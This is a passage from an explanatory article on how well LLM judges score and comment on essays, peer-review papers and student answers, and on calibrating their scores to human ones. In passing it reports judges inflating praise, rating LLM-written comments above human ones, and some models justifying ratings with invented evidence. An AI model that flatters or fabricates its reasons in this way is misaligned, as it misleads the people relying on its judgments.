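They also tried a compromise, in which the judge analyzes each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on LLMBar from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 67.2% to 64.1%.

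Weaker judges may do better when they score each answer separately than when they compare two, even on ordinary texts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o did best on RewardBench when choosing the better of two answers (90.5%), while Llama 3.1 8B did best with weighted scores for single answers (79.3%).

Probabilities are useful in pairwise comparison too. Suppose a judge prefers text A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. Its two verdicts conflict, which would normally count as a tie, but the average of 0.65 favors A. For Llama, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when the prompt allowed ties.

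### What the model's provider makes available

Weighted scores and the probability of "yes" require token probabilities, which many commercial models don't return in full. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their results partly for this reason. Probes require the model's activations, so in practice only the companies that run closed models can use probes on them, and everyone else is limited to open-weight models.

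Some services return only the most probable tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tested judges of images and text, used the top 20 tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned at each step and gave any missing score a probability of 0.00001. This does little harm on a 1–5 scale, because a token outside the top 20 has a probability below 5%, and usually far lower. But on a 1–100 scale, 20 tokens can't cover every score.

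A user who has no probabilities can run the prompt several times at a temperature of 1 and average the printed scores. Single scores for essays A and B above would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 20 runs each, the expected difference of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.18, so the averages would usually put the essays in the right order. With five runs each, the standard error would be 0.37, and the averages would fairly often be tied or in the wrong order. Repeated runs also suit judges that reason before scoring, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning. However, 20 runs cost about 20 times as much as one.

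Asking the judge to state a probability takes less compute. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 how likely it was that one answer was better than another, its stated probabilities missed the actual rates by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities. The test covered only one judge and one collection, and a stated probability is also a number the judge writes out, so it may cluster on round values as scores do.

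## Calibrating a judge against human scores

Calibration uses a set of human-scored texts to work out how to convert a judge's scores into the ones people would give. Weighted scores and pairwise comparison help a judge tell texts apart, but they don't put its scores on the human scale.

### From a scored sample to a corrected score

People and the judge first score the same random sample of the texts. A statistical method then finds the mapping from judge scores to human scores that best fits the sample, and this mapping converts the judge's scores for all the other texts. A second set of human-scored texts, not used in the fitting, shows how accurate the converted scores are.

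The simplest mapping adds the same number of points to every score. If people average 3.1 on the sample and the judge averages 2.5, it adds 0.6. A straight line can also stretch or shrink the scores:

corrected score = a + b × judge score

Judge Middle gave scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5 that should have been 2, 4, 4 and 6, and the line with a = −4 and b = 2 corrects all of them. The slope is above 1 because the judge's scores were compressed. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, advises investigating the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores when the slope is below about 0.3, because such scores barely follow human ones. The correlation is a safer guide, because a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores but are spread twice as widely has a slope of only 0.25, even though its scores are still informative.

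Morandi also recommends checking the average, the individual scores and the spread separately, because a judge that gave every text the average human score would match the average exactly but fail to distinguish one text from another.

### How many anchor essays

Sunkavalli tested several mappings on the Brazilian exam essays, fitting them on up to 100 human-scored "anchor" essays and checking them on 400 others. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the judges and 200 random splits of the essays.

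| Mapping | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Fixed offset | 10 | 167 |
| Fixed offset | 30 | 162 |
| Fixed offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Equipercentile mapping converts each judge score to the human score at the same percentile. If the judge scores an essay higher than 80% of the others, the essay receives the score that is higher than 80% of the human scores.

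Most of the improvement comes from the first ten essays, and Sunkavalli recommends using 30 to 100. Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. The typical uncalibrated judge did worse than that, and even the best mapping did only 26 points better.

More anchor essays would hardly help, because the correlation r between judge and human scores limits what a straight line can do:

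smallest possible error = SD(human) × √(1 − r²)

The judges' average correlation was about 0.515, which gives 154 points, the same as the measured result.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting to noise in the anchor sample. A simpler explanation is that this mapping gives the judge's scores the same spread as human scores. Any mapping that does so has an error of about SD(human) × √(2 − 2r), or 177 points here, even with unlimited anchors.

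Calibration thus involves a choice between accurate individual scores and a realistic spread. The best straight line keeps scores close to the average, as a hedging judge does, and here they have only about half the spread of human scores. Calibrating for the smallest error can therefore leave a judge's scores as compressed as before, or more so. The straight line is better for estimating each essay's score, while equipercentile mapping is better for estimating how many essays deserve top marks.

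Calibration can also change which judge a school would choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest uncalibrated error, 243 points, but its scores averaged 189 points too low. Removing that offset would reduce its error to √(243² − 189²), or about 153, narrowly the lowest of the twelve judges. Llama 3.3's error would only fall from 183 to 181.

A curved mapping can fit better than a line but needs more human scores. Morandi compared a line with a small neural network on a 1–5 scale, using GPT-4's scores in place of human ones and a simulated judge with a curved error that no line can fit. With 100 anchors, the two had similar average errors, and the line reproduced the spread of the scores better. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.320 and the line's was 0.359. The simulated error guaranteed that the network would fit better with enough anchors, but a real judge's errors may be closer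 to a straight line.

### At the pass mark

With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all ENEM essays. Adding a fixed offset based on 100 anchor essays reduced this to 10%, but the share of essays that wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16% because the offset raises every score, including those of essays that deserved to fail.

In total, wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26% of essays. Replacing the offset with a straight line gave the same figures. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration. The human ENEM scores contain errors too, so some of the 26% may be the markers' mistakes.

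### Three models, essay length and five cut-points

Rangel and Davalos achieved a much larger improvement on ASAP 2.0 by adding essay length to the mapping. Their method first calculates a continuous score for each essay:

s = β₀ + β₁ × (average of three models' scores) + β₂ × ln(number of words)

The method uses the three models that agree best with people on the calibration essays. It sets the three coefficients by least squares, the usual way to fit a line. Five cut-points then divide s into six bands, one for each score from 1 to 6. The cut-points are first placed so that each band's share of the calibration essays matches the share to which people gave that score. The method then moves them one at a time to maximize QWK on those essays.

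One run with 100 human-scored essays produced this formula:

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

The cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3, so its continuous score is −6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91 = 3.71. (Rangel and Davalos report 3.68 because they round the printed coefficients.) This falls between the third and fourth cut-points, so the essay's final score rises from 3 to 4. The human score was 5.

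Rangel and Davalos repeated the procedure with 40 random selections of calibration essays, each time testing it on the rest of the 1,000. The last two columns of the table are for 100 calibration essays.

| Method | QWK, 25 essays | QWK, 100 essays | QWK, 400 essays | Human 5s and 6s that got a 5 or 6 | Off by two or more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 9% | 6.6% |
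| Best model, cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Three best models, cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Length alone | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 | 58% | 6.1% |
| Three best models and length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 | 71% | 3.2% |

With 100 human-scored essays, the combination of models and length reached 0.758, about the same as the agreement between two human raters (0.745). It also largely removed the compression at the top of the scale.

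Calibrating a single model made it worse unless there were 400 human-scored essays. The model returns whole numbers, nearly all of them 2, 3 or 4, so the cut-points can only change the score of all essays with the same number together. To give any essay a 5, the method may have to turn every 4 into a 5, which finds about half of the best essays but triples the number of large errors. The average of three models can also fall on thirds of a point, so there are more places to set the cut-points. A probability-weighted score from one model should help for the same reason, but Rangel and Davalos did not try it.

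The highest cut-points also depend on very few essays. A random sample of 100 contains about seven essays that humans scored 5 or 6, and about one of those is a 6. A school could estimate these cut-points better by having teachers score extra essays that the judge rated highly, as long as the fitting accounts for high-rated essays being overrepresented.

### Is it fair to count words?

The table shows that correcting the scale is not enough to match human raters. Cut-points alone brought the three models to 0.621, and most of the remaining rise to 0.758 came from adding length, which provides new information about what the human raters rewarded rather than correcting the models' scale.

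Students could easily exploit the formula by padding their essays, as long as the padding didn't lower the models' scores. Doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to s, as much as raising the average model score by 1.7 points. If all three models give an essay a 3, it needs about 500 words for a final score of 4 and about 790 for a 5. A student who makes the same argument in fewer words would be at a disadvantage.

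The relationship between length and score also differs between topics. When Rangel and Davalos fitted the combined method on six essay topics and tested it on the seventh, QWK averaged 0.74. On the car-free cities topic, which had the longest essays, the method's QWK was 0.63, while the best uncalibrated model reached 0.70.

The paper's advice on length is inconsistent. It recommends against using length for decisions with serious consequences, but also suggests that schools combine it with model scores and send predicted extreme scores to teachers. The first recommendation is better for any exam where students might learn how the scoring works. Length is still a useful baseline, because a judge that predicts human scores no better than a word count adds little.

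### Using the judge's written reasons

Length is not the only thing a mapping can use besides the score. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, also used the judge's written reasons. In their method, the judge explains its assessment and gives a score as usual. A language model converts the explanation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. A regression then predicts the human score:

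predicted human score = c + w₀ × judge score + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Each e is one number in the embedding, and each w is a weight learned from human-scored texts. There are so many weights that the regression could fit noise in the sample, so the fitting penalizes large ones. If the explanation adds no useful information, the regression can set these weights to zero and use the original score.

Sahoo and colleagues tested this on summaries that people had rated on a 7-point scale and chatbot answers that people had rated on a 5-point scale. They used 859 of the rated summaries and 2,030 of the rated answers for fitting.

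| Judge and texts | Squared error, before and after | Spearman correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B, summaries | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.315 → 0.292 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 4.70 → 2.70 | 0.212 → 0.176 |
| Prometheus 7B, chatbot answers | 2.23 → 1.43 | 0.152 → 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chatbot answers | 2.19 → 1.37 | 0.186 → 0.243 |

Errors fell sharply, but the ordering improved only for the chatbot answers. The paper's errors and Pearson correlations imply that simply giving every text the average human score would achieve at least 85% of each reduction in error, with a squared error of at most about 2.8 on the summaries and 1.5 on the chatbot answers. The paper's main comparison doesn't include a mapping that uses only the judge's score, so it doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed.

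A version of the method that chooses between two answers gives better evidence that the judge's explanations matter. The judge explains and scores each answer separately, and the regression uses the difference between the two embeddings. On pairs in which one answer contained a deliberate flaw, Llama's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 80.0% with 680 labeled pairs. Its explanations evidently contained signs of the flaw that its scores didn't reflect. On a second dataset, which used GPT-4's rankings as the standard, the method reached only 63.5%, lower than the 71.0% Llama achieved by comparing the answers directly.

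The first paper reported that the method could outperform a judge ten times larger. The 2026 journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, claims only that it is competitive with a larger model and with fine-tuning. *SAJA* describes a related method for services that don't return token probabilities. The judge fills in a fixed rubric in one call, and a small trained model converts the answers into a score.

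### A model of the gap between judges and people

A regression on embeddings can predict human scores without showing why the judge's scores differ. Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, designed a statistical model, Bridge, to do both. It assumes that each text has an underlying value Z(human), which determines how likely people are to give it each score. The judge's version of this value is a distorted copy:

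Z(judge) = β × Z(human) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurable feature such as length, and each γ measures how much more or less the judge rewards that feature than people do. The probability of a score above a cut-off α is 1 / (1 + e^−(Z − α)), where Z is the underlying value.

If an answer has a human value of 1 and the cut-off between a 3 and a 4 is 0, there is a 73% chance that people give it at least a 4. If the answer is also one standard deviation longer than average, β is 1 and the judge's γ for length is −0.5, then Z(judge) is 0.5. With the same cut-off, the chance that the judge gives it at least a 4 is 62%.

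To fit the model, Polo and colleagues obtain the judge's probability for each score, either directly or by running the prompt 50 times. They convert these probabilities into Z(judge), then use human scores to estimate β, the γs and the human cut-offs. Solving the equation for Z(human) gives the corrected value.

Bridge was tested with six judges on 2,780 answers rated on a five-level scale and 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Even without any features, 20 to 320 human labels were enough to improve the judges' average accuracy and make their probabilities more realistic. Ordinary logistic regression on the same probabilities also helped, matching Bridge on Chatbot Arena but doing worse on the rated answers, so having some human labels matters more than Bridge's particular structure. Adding human-scored examples to the judge's prompt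 worked less well than either method.

On both collections, all six judges rewarded length less than people did. This agrees with the ASAP 2.0 results. It is also compatible with the common finding that LLM judges favor long answers, because a judge can favor them less strongly than people do. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less credit than people did for creativity and engagement, and more for bold text.

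These estimates are associations and do not prove what causes a judge's choices. If the model leaves out a feature that affects scores and tends to accompany length, the estimate for length will include part of that feature's effect. Like reweighting attributes for style, correcting for features relies on weights that may not suit another kind of text.

### Ties and wrong orderings

Calibration that uses only the judge's score can't separate two texts that the judge scored equally. If the calibrated score always rises with the judge's score, the order of the other texts stays the same too. Landesberg proved this and tested it on five judges that picked the best of four chatbot answers. Calibration raised the overall correlation with the reference scores by an average of 23% but barely changed the quality of the chosen answers.

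Landesberg's main judge, GPT-5, scored coarsely. It could use any whole number from 0 to 100, but it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Adding answer length to the calibration broke some of these ties and improved the choices slightly. But length did not reliably favor the better answer, and among pairs with different scores, the judges then put a smaller share in the right order.

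Calibration that uses only the score also can't correct a judge's mistakes about particular texts. If a judge gives a 4 both to an essay that deserves a 5 and to one that deserves a 3, calibration moves both scores by the same amount. Extra information such as length or written reasons can separate the two essays, but only if it is related to the judge's mistakes.

### When the model or the task changes

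A mapping from judge scores to human scores is valid only for the judge and the kind of text used to fit it. Sunkavalli found that judges' severity relative to people shifted between the Brazilian and American essays, by amounts ranging from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. An offset fitted on one exam could therefore move a judge's scores on another further from the human scores.

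A new version of the judge causes the same problem. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-scored essays removes, on average, the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but a single correction would typically be off by about 7 points.

Sunkavalli also evaluated a small test for detecting such changes. Both versions score the same 20 essays three times each, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. For four of the five version changes in the audit, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm 4–6% of the time.

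Tracking QWK on 20 essays was less sensitive, with a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift. It also requires human scores, whereas the paired test needs only the judge's own. A school that saves its judge's scores for a fixed set of essays can run the paired test even after the provider has withdrawn the old version.

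## When written comments are worth more than the score

Peer review lets researchers compare an LLM judge's comments directly with its scores, because reviewers give both. At the large machine-learning conferences, each reviewer rates the paper and lists its strengths and weaknesses. The authors reply, and a senior researcher then reads everything and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Many of these reviews are public, so researchers can have a model review the same papers and compare its reviews with the human ones.

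### A 6 or 7 for almost every paper

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (January 2026), Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The prompt contained the conference's guidelines and did not ask for leniency or harshness. To measure quality independently, the researchers set aside one human review of each paper and grouped the papers by that review's rating.

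The remaining human reviewers gave higher ratings to the better groups. GPT-4o's ratings stayed almost entirely between 6 and 7 out of 10 and barely rose with quality. A rating above 5 favors acceptance, so GPT-4o in effect recommended accepting nearly every paper, including ones that people would have rejected. A conference could not use these ratings to choose between papers.

People who review with an LLM's help do better. Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and two similar conferences, using word frequencies to estimate how much of each review an LLM had written. At ICLR, reviewers who used an LLM rated a paper about a quarter of a point higher than other reviewers of the same paper. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points on the weakest papers and disappeared on better ones. These reviewers may be more lenient to begin with, but their ratings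 still separated good papers from bad ones, so they evidently did not just copy the model's score.

In another experiment, GPT-4o received the human reviews of 230 ICLR papers and recommended accepting 44 (19%), all of them among the 107 (47%) that the conference had accepted. It was therefore too strict when it relied on human reviews, although it had been far too lenient when it rated papers itself. It also judged quality much better with the reviews, but these probably included the human ratings, so the written comments may not explain all of the improvement.

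### Three newer models on 300 submissions

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted for talks, which ICLR reserves for a small number of papers. The three groups covered similar topics. Each model could rate a paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

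No model gave a 0 or a 10, although human reviewers used both. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The median was 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected papers with both GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 and 6 with Gemini. Human ratings clearly separated talks (median 6.5) from posters (median 5.33), but none of the models' ratings did.

The published test statistics also show how well each set of ratings separates accepted from rejected papers. They are consistent with a sample of 150 papers (100 accepted and 50 rejected), but not with 300. If the sample was 150, GPT-5.4 rated a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, counting ties as half. The average human rating did so 92% of the time. The comparison favors people because an average of several reviewers is less noisy than one review, and because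 the conference used the human ratings to make its decisions.

The models' comments overlapped with people's more than their scores did. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted every weakness reviewers listed into 14 themes. Both people and models often criticized the experiments, the theory, the novelty and the clarity of the writing. Models complained more often about missing comparisons with existing methods, and people about computing costs.

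However, reviewers who raise the same theme agree only weakly. Two reviewers can both ask for more comparisons but have different ones in mind, and the same request could be made of almost any machine-learning paper.

### Matching concerns one by one

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, used a stricter test. They collected 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 articles from *Nature Communications*, in the versions the reviewers had read, because a later version may already have fixed what the reviewers criticized. Three models reviewed every paper. GPT-5.5 then split all the reviews into separate concerns, and the researchers counted how many of the human reviewers' concerns each model had also raised.

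The ratings in the table are only for ICLR because the journal's reviewers don't give ratings. The last column appears to combine both sources and covers the 514 human concerns classed as essential.

| Reviewer | Average rating | Accepted papers minus rejected papers | Correlation with human ratings | Essential human concerns also raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | +0.87 | 0.62 | 46% |
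| Qwen3-VL 235B | 7.9 | +0.09 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 22% |
| People | 4.3 | +1.53 | – | – |

The difference between comments and ratings was clearest for Qwen and Llama. Their ratings contained almost no information about which papers people preferred, yet each model raised about a quarter of the essential concerns in its comments. GPT-5 raised nearly half of them, and its ratings were also informative, though about 2.5 points too high on average.

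The three models were also more likely to raise the serious concerns that humans had raised than the trivial ones. GPT-5 covered 46% of the essential concerns, 34% of the recommended changes and 12% of the minor concerns. A model that only listed small complaints would probably show the opposite pattern.

But the models' lists were very long. GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. The typical GPT-5 review contained 36 separate concerns, and the typical human review 11. At ICLR, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses people had raised, while one human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. When Fichtl and colleagues limited every review to the number of weaknesses in an average human review, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. Its advantage therefore comes from listing more weaknesses, and whoever wrote the paper has to read them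 all.

Some of the overlap may also come from concerns that would fit any paper. Matching each model review to the human concerns about a different paper would show how much. If a review of the wrong paper still covered 20% of the essential concerns, the results for Qwen and Llama would be very little evidence that they can identify a paper's specific problems.

The text of the reviews had the same positive bias as the ratings. The prompt did not ask for a verdict, but 47 of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". Such phrases appeared in 21 of Qwen's 50 reviews, 16 of GPT-5's and 44 of 192 human ones. An author can usually ignore this praise and still use the specific criticisms.

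### Feedback on nearly 19,000 reviews

Overlap with human concerns doesn't show whether anyone acts on an LLM's comments. The largest trial to measure this is *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025). The researchers randomly selected half of all reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive private feedback from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system looked for vague comments, questions already answered in the submitted paper, and unprofessional remarks, but did not suggest new criticisms of the paper.

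The system filtered out bad feedback in several steps. Two copies of the model wrote suggestions separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked feedback that merely repeated the reviewer's words or offered no constructive suggestion. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

Reviewers revised 27% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group, which received none. The feedback therefore led to a revision in about one case in six.

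In one example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The feedback pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The reviewer could check the table in seconds without having to trust the system.

Two researchers who did not know which version was the revised one preferred it in 89 of 100 cases. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these cases from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result is weak evidence about the average review. The revised reviews were also longer, which may have influenced the researchers' preference.

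The trial offers only indirect evidence that LLM comments help authors, because the feedback was on the reviews, not the papers. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for feedback, perhaps because clearer criticism is easier to answer. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

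### Liked, accurate, or useful for the next draft

A comment can please the person who receives it, be correct, or improve the next draft. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another, and most studies measure only whether people like the comments.

There is strong evidence that people like written comments from LLM judges. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), every paper in the main program received one clearly labeled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and organizers. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for research. The survey was optional, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

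In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025) had GPT-4o comment on short written arguments from two quizzes in a university physics course, 730 from one and 565 from the other. Most students found the comments "mostly useful" and "mostly accurate".

Students who had solved the physics problem incorrectly rated the comments about as highly as those who had solved it correctly. Allen and colleagues find this promising, but it also makes the accuracy ratings hard to interpret, because a student who misunderstands the physics can't easily judge whether a comment about it is right. The students received the comments one to two weeks after writing, and the study did not measure whether they learned anything.

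Experts can judge the comments' quality better. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 answers from an introductory programming course. The students had to explain in plain English what a short piece of code does. A good comment would help them improve their answer without giving the solution away. Three researchers scored each comment from 0 to 2 on five qualities, such as whether it identified a flaw and offered usable guidance. They did not know who had written it.

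The comments from o1 averaged 8.5 out of 10. Only two of the nine assistants averaged higher, the best at 9.6. The model's main advantage was consistency, since 79% of its comments scored at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. Length may explain part of this advantage. The model's comments averaged 61 words, while seven of the assistants averaged fewer than 40. But the assistant who wrote the most, at 83 words, averaged only 7.8 out of 10.

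Comments can look good to experts and still contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 explained the errors in 30 student programs. Teaching assistants ranked its explanations about as highly as those of the best human. The model found at least one real error in 28 of the programs, but half of its explanations contained at least one false statement. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a high ranking still doesn't replace checking whether the comments are accurate.

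### Evidence about the next draft

The most direct evidence about revision comes from *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomized trial with 354 students in an economics course. For one group, teaching assistants commented on the students' essays as usual. For the other, an LLM suggested comments that the assistants could adopt, edit or dismiss. The students then revised their essays, and the revisions were significantly better when the assistants had received suggestions.

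The improvement was larger when assistants adopted more of the suggestions. That part of the result is weaker evidence, because the assistants chose how many to adopt, and those who adopted more may have differed in other ways. The trial tested comments that a person had approved, so it doesn't show that students would benefit as much from receiving the LLM's suggestions directly.

Chen and colleagues summarize a trial in which Meyer and colleagues tested direct feedback with 459 tenth-grade students of English. One group revised an argumentative essay with comments from GPT-3.5, and the other revised with only a general instruction to improve the text. All the students then wrote a new essay on another topic. The table gives each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

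| Outcome | Difference between groups (d) |
|---|---|
| How useful students found the feedback | 1.19 |
| Quality of the revised essay | 0.19 |
| Quality of the next essay, without feedback | 0.13 (could be chance) |

If the results follow a bell curve, the average student with LLM comments found the feedback more useful than 88% of the control group found their general instruction, but revised better than only 58% of that group. A survey alone would have made the comments seem far more effective than they were. The control group received no specific comments, so the trial doesn't show how GPT-3.5 compares with a teacher.

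Trials in programming courses found a similar gap between immediate help and lasting learning. In one with 257 students, also summarized by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations of error messages improved students' final scores while they were available, but almost all the benefits disappeared when the researchers withdrew them. However, a trial with 269 trainee teachers found a small lasting effect. Trainees who received individual comments from GPT-4 justified their decisions better on a new case than those who received a standard explanation written by an expert.

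The lack of lasting learning matters a great deal to a school, though it may not matter to a writer who mainly wants to improve one text.

### When the scores are better than the comments

LLM judges' comments are not always more reliable than their scores. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (October 2026), Zhao, Jiao and Xu analyzed 3,041 exam answers by computer science students in Spain. A teacher had given each answer a grade from 0 to 10 and a written comment. Three inexpensive models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Google did the same, using the teacher's ideal answer as a reference.

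The models' scores correlated with the teacher's grades at 0.79 to 0.82. On average, the Google model scored 0.06 points too high, DeepSeek 0.55 points too low and Qwen 1.28 points too high. This fits the earlier finding that judges do well when they can compare an answer with a correct one.

The comments were less informative about what students had misunderstood. The table shows how often each kind of remark appeared in comments on the weakest answers, which the teacher graded 0 to 2.

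| Remark | Teacher | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Points out a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Includes praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Suggests an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |

The models' comments mostly listed expected points that were missing and suggested adding them, but rarely identified misunderstandings. A student who has confused two concepts may respond to such a comment by adding detail to a mistaken answer. The tone of the models' comments also stayed positive on the weakest answers, while the teacher's became slightly negative, so the wording gave students little sign of how serious the problem was.

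The method exaggerates some of these differences. The researchers classified the comments by searching for words such as "confus" and "incorrect", which misses comments that explain an error in other words. The teacher's comments were also more than twice as long, averaging 59 words, which left more room to diagnose a mistake. The prompt apparently did not ask the models to look for misconceptions, though doing so might have helped.

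The models also returned separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology. These scores correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99, so they mostly repeated a single overall judgment and added little diagnostic detail. In this case, the total score was the most trustworthy part of the output.

### LLM judges overrate LLM comments

Developers often use a second LLM to check whether a model's comments are good, but LLM judges tend to rate such comments more highly than people do. When o1 scored the comments on programming answers, it rated its own comments higher than the three researchers had, and the teaching assistants' comments lower.

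The preference extends to other models' writing. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 score the ICLR reviews from 1 to 7. It gave its own reviews an average of 6.7, Qwen's 5.8, and the human reviews 3.5. Qwen's reviews scored much higher than the human ones even though Qwen's ratings were almost useless for telling accepted papers from rejected ones. GPT-5 may prefer thorough, well-organized text in general.

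In the essay experiment by Jordan and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini compared comments from Gemma 3 12B with published comments by exam experts. It rated Gemma's comments more specific and more helpful in every case. Two researchers made the same comparison for 12 pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. The two researchers agreed fairly well (an average kappa of 0.578 over five criteria), but o4-mini barely agreed with the final human choices (0.139).

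The judge's kappa was exactly zero for both specificity and helpfulness, which may not be as bad as it sounds. A judge that picks the same side every time has a kappa of zero, however often people agree with it. The result shows that the judge did not distinguish between the pairs, but not how often people preferred the expert's comments, and 12 pairs would be too few to settle that.

The people who receive comments may also value different things than LLM judges do. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings of LLM-written comments on biology questions with those of 321 Japanese high school students. Where a model and the students differed by at least one point on the three-point scale, the model nearly always gave the higher rating. GPT-5 did so in all 65 such cases. The largest share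 of these, 29, involved comments designed to include all the information needed for the correct answer. The models also overrated comments full of arrows and other symbols.

Some of the models justified their ratings with invented evidence, such as saying a comment was consistent with the teacher's explanation or the textbook when the prompt contained neither. A written reason can therefore be false even when it sounds like a normal explanation.

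An LLM's idea of good feedback may not match what improves a text. *FeedEval* (2026) describes a system, also called FeedEval, for selecting useful comments on essays. In its tests, essays did not consistently improve more with comments that GPT-5.1 had rated highly than with comments it had rated poorly. Comments selected by FeedEval did lead to larger improvements. Two very small language models made the revisions and a third model scored them, so the result may not hold for students.

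### Flaws that a judge can miss

A judge's comments are also incomplete, which can be serious, as a professional exam shows. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models did well on the multiple-choice questions, but the official examiners passed none of them on the written part, which required drafting a legal judgment for a realistic case.

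LLM judges often disagreed with the examiners about the written answers. Karp and colleagues list invented content, incorrect legal citations and weak reasoning among the models' main faults. The models had also performed satisfactorily in the researchers' earlier tests, which suggests that automatic evaluation missed flaws the examiners considered decisive.

A judge's written comments are much better evidence that a particular problem exists than that there are no others. A reader can easily confirm a false citation once someone points it out, but may never look for it if the comments don't mention it.

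### Why a comment can be useful when the score is not

A specific comment directs the writer to part of the text. If a judge objects that a paragraph repeats the previous one, the writer can read both and decide whether the objection is right. The writer can't check a score of 6 by rereading the essay, and would have to learn how the judge and other people score similar essays.

Checking also limits the harm from mistakes, because readers can reject a wrong comment and still use the others, which they can't do with parts of a score. The ICLR system produced 69,836 suggestions, and reviewers adopted about 18% of them. That rate doesn't measure accuracy, since many of the other suggestions went to reviewers who made no changes. But reviewers who did revise could take two suggestions out of three.

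Comments don't require a shared scale either. A strict judge and a lenient one can both notice that an essay's conclusion introduces a new argument, even if one gives the essay a 5 and the other an 8. This is consistent with the evidence on style, where judges that preferred different texts still mostly agreed on which was clearer or more detailed.

Finally, a comment can contain information that is missing from the score. For example, a judge may describe a serious flaw and still give its usual 7. Sahoo and colleagues could sometimes predict human preferences better from a judge's written reasons than from its scores.

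These advantages apply only to comments that make a specific claim. A comment like "The writing could be more engaging" is about as informative as a score, because it doesn't identify a passage, can't be checked and could apply to almost any draft.

### A draft that scores 7 out of 10

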